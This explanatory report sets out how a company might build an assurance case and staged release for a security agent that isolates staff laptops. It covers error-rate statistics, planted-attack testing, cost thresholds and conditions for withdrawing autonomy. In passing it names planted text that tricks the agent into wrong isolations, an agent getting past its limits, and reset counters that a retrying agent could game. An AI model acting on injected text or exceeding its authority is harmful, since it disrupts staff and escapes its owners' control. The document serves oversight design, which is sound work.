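An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with each claim tied to evidence. It also lists defeaters, findings that would undo a claim. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, recommends that the main claim identify the system and model versions, the operating conditions, the system's authority and the acceptable risk.

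*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example about a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The example's main claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. The number and the time limit are useful, but the claim also covers any updates made during those months, and tests of the current version can't support a claim about versions that don't exist yet.

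The company with the laptops could make this claim: "From 1 March to 31 May 2027, the agent may isolate up to five staff laptops an hour, and 15 a day, using its current model and instructions. At most 2% of its isolations will involve healthy laptops, and an analyst can reconnect any laptop within 30 minutes." The company then needs to support four narrower claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
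|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: at most 2% of isolations hit healthy laptops | Past cases, silent running and approved isolations, each with a confirmed outcome | A new model; one ordinary program that repeatedly triggers isolations; planted text that makes the agent isolate a healthy laptop |
| Limits: the agent can't isolate a server or exceed its caps, and analysts can reverse its actions | Forbidden requests sent from the agent's own account; restoration drills | Another credential that gets past the limits; a laptop that can't reconnect |
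| Record: someone new to a case can reconstruct it | Ten random cases reconstructed from the audit trail; a comparison with the endpoint tool's own log | An isolation that appears in the tool's log but not in the trail |
| Ownership: the head of security operations knows the error rates and can stop the agent | A signed decision; a stop drill at night; a contract that requires notice of model changes | A change without notice; the owner's departure without a successor |

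A strong result on one claim can't make up for a failure on another. For example, if the audit trail is missing some isolations, the company can't rely on the accuracy figures, because the missing cases may be the ones the system got wrong.

According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), traditional assurance cases assume that the system and the evidence stay fairly stable and that people manage changes. An agent can break all three assumptions, so the company has to keep the case up to date, recording changes in the agent's authority and events that invalidate the evidence.

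### From old cases to a limited release

In the first stage, replay, the agent reinvestigates two years of past cases using only the evidence available when each alert arrived. The company has to remove notes added later, since a ticket that ends with "confirmed malware" reveals the answer. It should also check that the vendor did not use the same cases to tune the agent.

The company can use some cases to set the confidence the agent needs and others to test that setting. Canale did something similar for the detection stage of his simulated system, setting alert thresholds on three runs and applying them to seven others. The system still found 71% of attacks, but it averaged 11 false alarms a day against a limit of 10 and exceeded the limit in four of the seven runs. The pass mark in replay therefore needs some margin.

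Requiring higher confidence before an agent acts may not help much. When Canale raised the confidence threshold for automatic containment from 80% to 95%, the share of wrong actions fell only from about 12% to 9%.

In the second stage, silent running, the agent judges live alerts alongside the analysts for three months and records what it would have isolated. It has no permission to act, and the analysts don't see its verdicts. This measures the agent without a reviewer's help, on the company's current software and staff habits. The company learns nothing about how attackers respond to an isolation, because the agent doesn't carry any out.

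In the third stage, the agent prepares each isolation, and an analyst records an independent judgement before deciding whether to approve it. Every wrong proposal counts as an error, even if the analyst stopped it. This stage also shows how long approval takes, whether the endpoint tool isolates the right machine, and whether analysts can restore it on time.

In the last stage, a limited release, the agent acts alone on 300 laptops during office hours, isolating at most two an hour. The company leaves out payroll and other teams whose work can't wait. At the usual rate, the agent would isolate only two or three of these laptops a month, so the release mainly tests the caps, the expiry and the help desk. If they work, the company can add more laptops and then extend the release to nights.

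### How many clean isolations are enough?

Suppose the agent's true error rate is *p* and its errors are independent. The chance of *n* isolations without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This shortcut is known as the rule of three.

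| Isolations without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Time needed at 20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2 weeks |
| 60 | 4.9% | 3 months |
| 150 | 2.0% | 7.5 months |
| 300 | 1.0% | 15 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12.5 years |

So 300 clean isolations support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on computer networks, uses the same rule and concludes that a claim of damage in under 1% of runs needs a few hundred runs per test condition. The company in the example can't wait 12 years, so it can't realistically demonstrate a rate of 0.1% from live isolations alone. It has to rely on its caps and on quick restoration to limit the harm from the remaining errors.

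Ten correct isolations are too few to rule out an agent that is wrong a quarter of the time. The 25.9% bound is not the probability that the next isolation will be wrong.

Good agents can also fail a requirement of no errors. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has less than an even chance of completing 150 isolations without an error. The company can allow for this by extending the trial after an error. With one error, it needs about 236 isolations in total to support the 2% claim.

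A company deciding whether to widen an agent's autonomy should count every trial, including the failures, rather than restart the count after each failure. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, describe a control system from their company, Pheo, that resets its counter after every rejected action. To support an error rate below 5%, an agent needs 59 clean approvals in a row. They calculate that an agent that fails 5% of the time would need 392 approvals on average to reach that streak, and they present this as a burden on reviewers. The reset also makes the test unreliable, because an agent that can keep restarting will eventually pass.

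### Why the real evidence is weaker

The formula assumes independent trials, but security incidents often come in groups. Suppose the agent correctly isolates 300 laptops, and ten at a time had opened the same malicious attachment. If it would have judged all ten laptops in a group the same way, the company has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%. For partly related cases, a common approximation is

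effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is how strongly the outcomes within a group are correlated, from 0 to 1. With *r* at 0.5, the 300 isolations are worth about 55, for an upper bound of around 5%. The company should therefore count separate incidents. It should also be careful about adding the stages together, because replay and silent running may share the same gap in the logs.

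Human approval can make the agent look better than it is. Taneja and Weber point out that a record of approved actions shows how the agent performs under review, but the company needs to know how it will perform without review. If analysts rejected ten bad proposals and approved 150 good ones, the approved actions look perfect, but the agent was wrong in ten of 160 cases. They know of no way to infer unreviewed performance from the approval record alone, which is a good reason for silent running.

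Attackers also adapt, and one who learns which activity makes the agent isolate a laptop can produce that activity on healthy machines. Past isolations, however many, can't put an upper limit on such errors, because the attacker deliberately makes the new cases unlike the old ones. The company can have testers try to provoke wrong isolations, but the caps are more dependable protection.

A model update can immediately invalidate evidence gathered on the previous model. Kang and Hsu (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three models the same rules and memory and tested them 5,760 times in 12 regulated fields. Some changes of model significantly altered the agent's decisions under pressure and others did not, although every model's self-reports indicated full compliance. A new model's self-reported compliance with the old policy is therefore no substitute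 for testing what it does.

Results can change even when the model's name stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test in which code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next day. The paper suggests that an unannounced change to the service was the cause, but randomness could also explain a single failure.

If the vendor changes the model every month, the company will never have more than about 20 live isolations by the same version. Even with no errors, 20 isolations support only the claim that the error rate is below 13.9%. The company can rerun the old cases and planted attacks within a day or two, but it can't collect live evidence any faster. It should negotiate the right to keep one model version for several months.

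Even at a 2% error rate, the agent would isolate about five healthy laptops a year. Taneja and Weber add that a company that tests many permissions separately will approve some by luck. If 100 permissions all have error rates right at their limits, about five will still pass a 95% test.

### Planted attacks for rare misses

Missed attacks are much harder to count than wrong isolations. Suppose the agent judges 9,900 alerts harmless, but five of them are real attacks. If analysts check a random 300, the sample has an 86% chance of containing none of the five, so a clean sample barely supports the claim that the agent catches every attack.

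Planted attacks solve this problem because the company knows how many there are. By the rule of three, an agent that catches all 300 planted attacks probably misses fewer than 1% of similar ones. The attacks need to differ from one another, because 300 copies of one phishing email provide far less evidence than 300 different attacks. They should also include methods the agent's developers did not prepare for, since Canale's detection rules did far worse against such methods.

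The company needs these tests even though its agent can't dismiss alerts, because analysts may start to assume that a laptop the agent left connected is safe. Giving the analysts some of the same planted attacks, without the agent's verdicts, would show whether the agent misses more than they do.

### The cost of an error and the cost of delay

The company also has to decide whether 2% is the right limit. Suppose it compares isolating a machine at once with waiting for an analyst who never makes a mistake. Let *p* now be the share of isolations that hit real attacks, *q* the chance that an attacker spreads during the wait, *L* the extra loss if that happens, and *C* the cost of cutting off a healthy machine. Acting at once is cheaper if

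*p* × *q* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which means that *p* must be greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *qL*). The laptop figures below are assumptions. The server figures come from the earlier examples of a wrong isolation and a missed intrusion.

| Machine | Cost of a wrong isolation | Extra loss if the attack spreads | Share that must be right if *q* is 5% | Share that must be right if *q* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
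| Staff laptop | $300 | $50,000 | 11% | 38% |
| Order server, offline for 4 hours | $400,000 | $2 million | 80% | 95% |
| Order server, restored in 10 minutes | about $17,000 | $2 million | 14% | 45% |

On these assumptions, immediate isolation of laptops would save money even if most isolations were wrong. Rehearsed restoration cuts the accuracy required for the server from 80% to 14% when *q* is 5%.

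The cost calculation alone doesn't justify accepting such high error rates, because the $300 covers only a few hours lost by one person. Several wrong isolations in one team could cost far more, and employees might start to avoid the security software. A 2% limit is much stricter than the calculation requires, which leaves a margin for these harms.

The least certain number is *q*. The company can estimate it during the approval stage by recording how often an attacker moved on before the analyst answered. If this never happens in 60 real attacks, *q* is probably below 5%, but it could be close to zero. If *q* is 0.1%, the required share for laptops rises to 86%. A company whose analysts already respond in time has much less to gain from bounded autonomy.

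*From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) applies similar reasoning to network isolation, using estimates based on the attack on MGM Resorts. It assumes a containment cost of $15 million, an expected loss of $92.58 million and a 73.9% probability of successful exploitation. On these figures, isolation is worthwhile once the estimated chance of an attack reaches 15 ÷ (0.739 × 92.58), or about 22%. If successful exploitation is only 45% likely, the threshold rises to 36%. An agent that automatically applies such a formula relies on guessed numbers, so the accountable owner should approve them and check how much the result changes if they are wrong.

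### When to lower autonomy

The company should write down the conditions for withdrawing autonomy before the agent starts to act alone, because people may be reluctant to give up a tool once they depend on it. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for training agents on the job, requires evidence and a recorded human decision to raise an agent's autonomy, but lowers it automatically when quality falls.

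Some events should return the agent to approved autonomy at once:

- The vendor changes the model or the agent's instructions.
- An isolation is missing from the audit trail.
- The agent gets past a limit, or planted text causes a wrong isolation.
- The accountable owner leaves without a successor, or the permission expires.
- A restoration drill fails or takes too long, which is also a reason for suspension in the scheme by Kang and colleagues.

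Occasional errors need a threshold, and the matrix's example of two false isolations in a quarter suits this company, where the agent makes about 60 isolations in that time. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would reach the threshold in about 4% of quarters, one with a rate of 2% in about a third, and one with a rate of 5% in about 81%. At ten times the volume, even an agent with a 0.5% error rate would average three false isolations a quarter, so a larger company should set a higher threshold.

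Missed attacks need their own trigger, such as the agent overlooking a planted attack when it has caught similar ones before. Some designs lack such a trigger. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes an architecture for running large networks. The architecture promotes agents according to how many incidents they resolve correctly and how quickly, and reviews them if people often override their decisions. In a SOC, those measures could reward an agent that closes alerts too fast. Overrides may also become rare because reviewers have stopped checking.

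Lowering the agent's autonomy must also affect actions already under way. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes giving each state of an agent's authority a version number. If the authority shrinks while an action is waiting, the number changes, and the system that would carry out the action rejects the old approval. This would help when a request to isolate an offline laptop is waiting for it to reconnect. Shajari tested the idea only in simulated financial trading.

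Attackers could exploit automatic demotion too. An intruder might provoke two false isolations in the afternoon so that the agent has to wait for approval that night. The company can make this tactic less useful by calling in an on-duty analyst whenever the agent loses its autonomy, and by investigating what caused the false isolations before restoring that autonomy.
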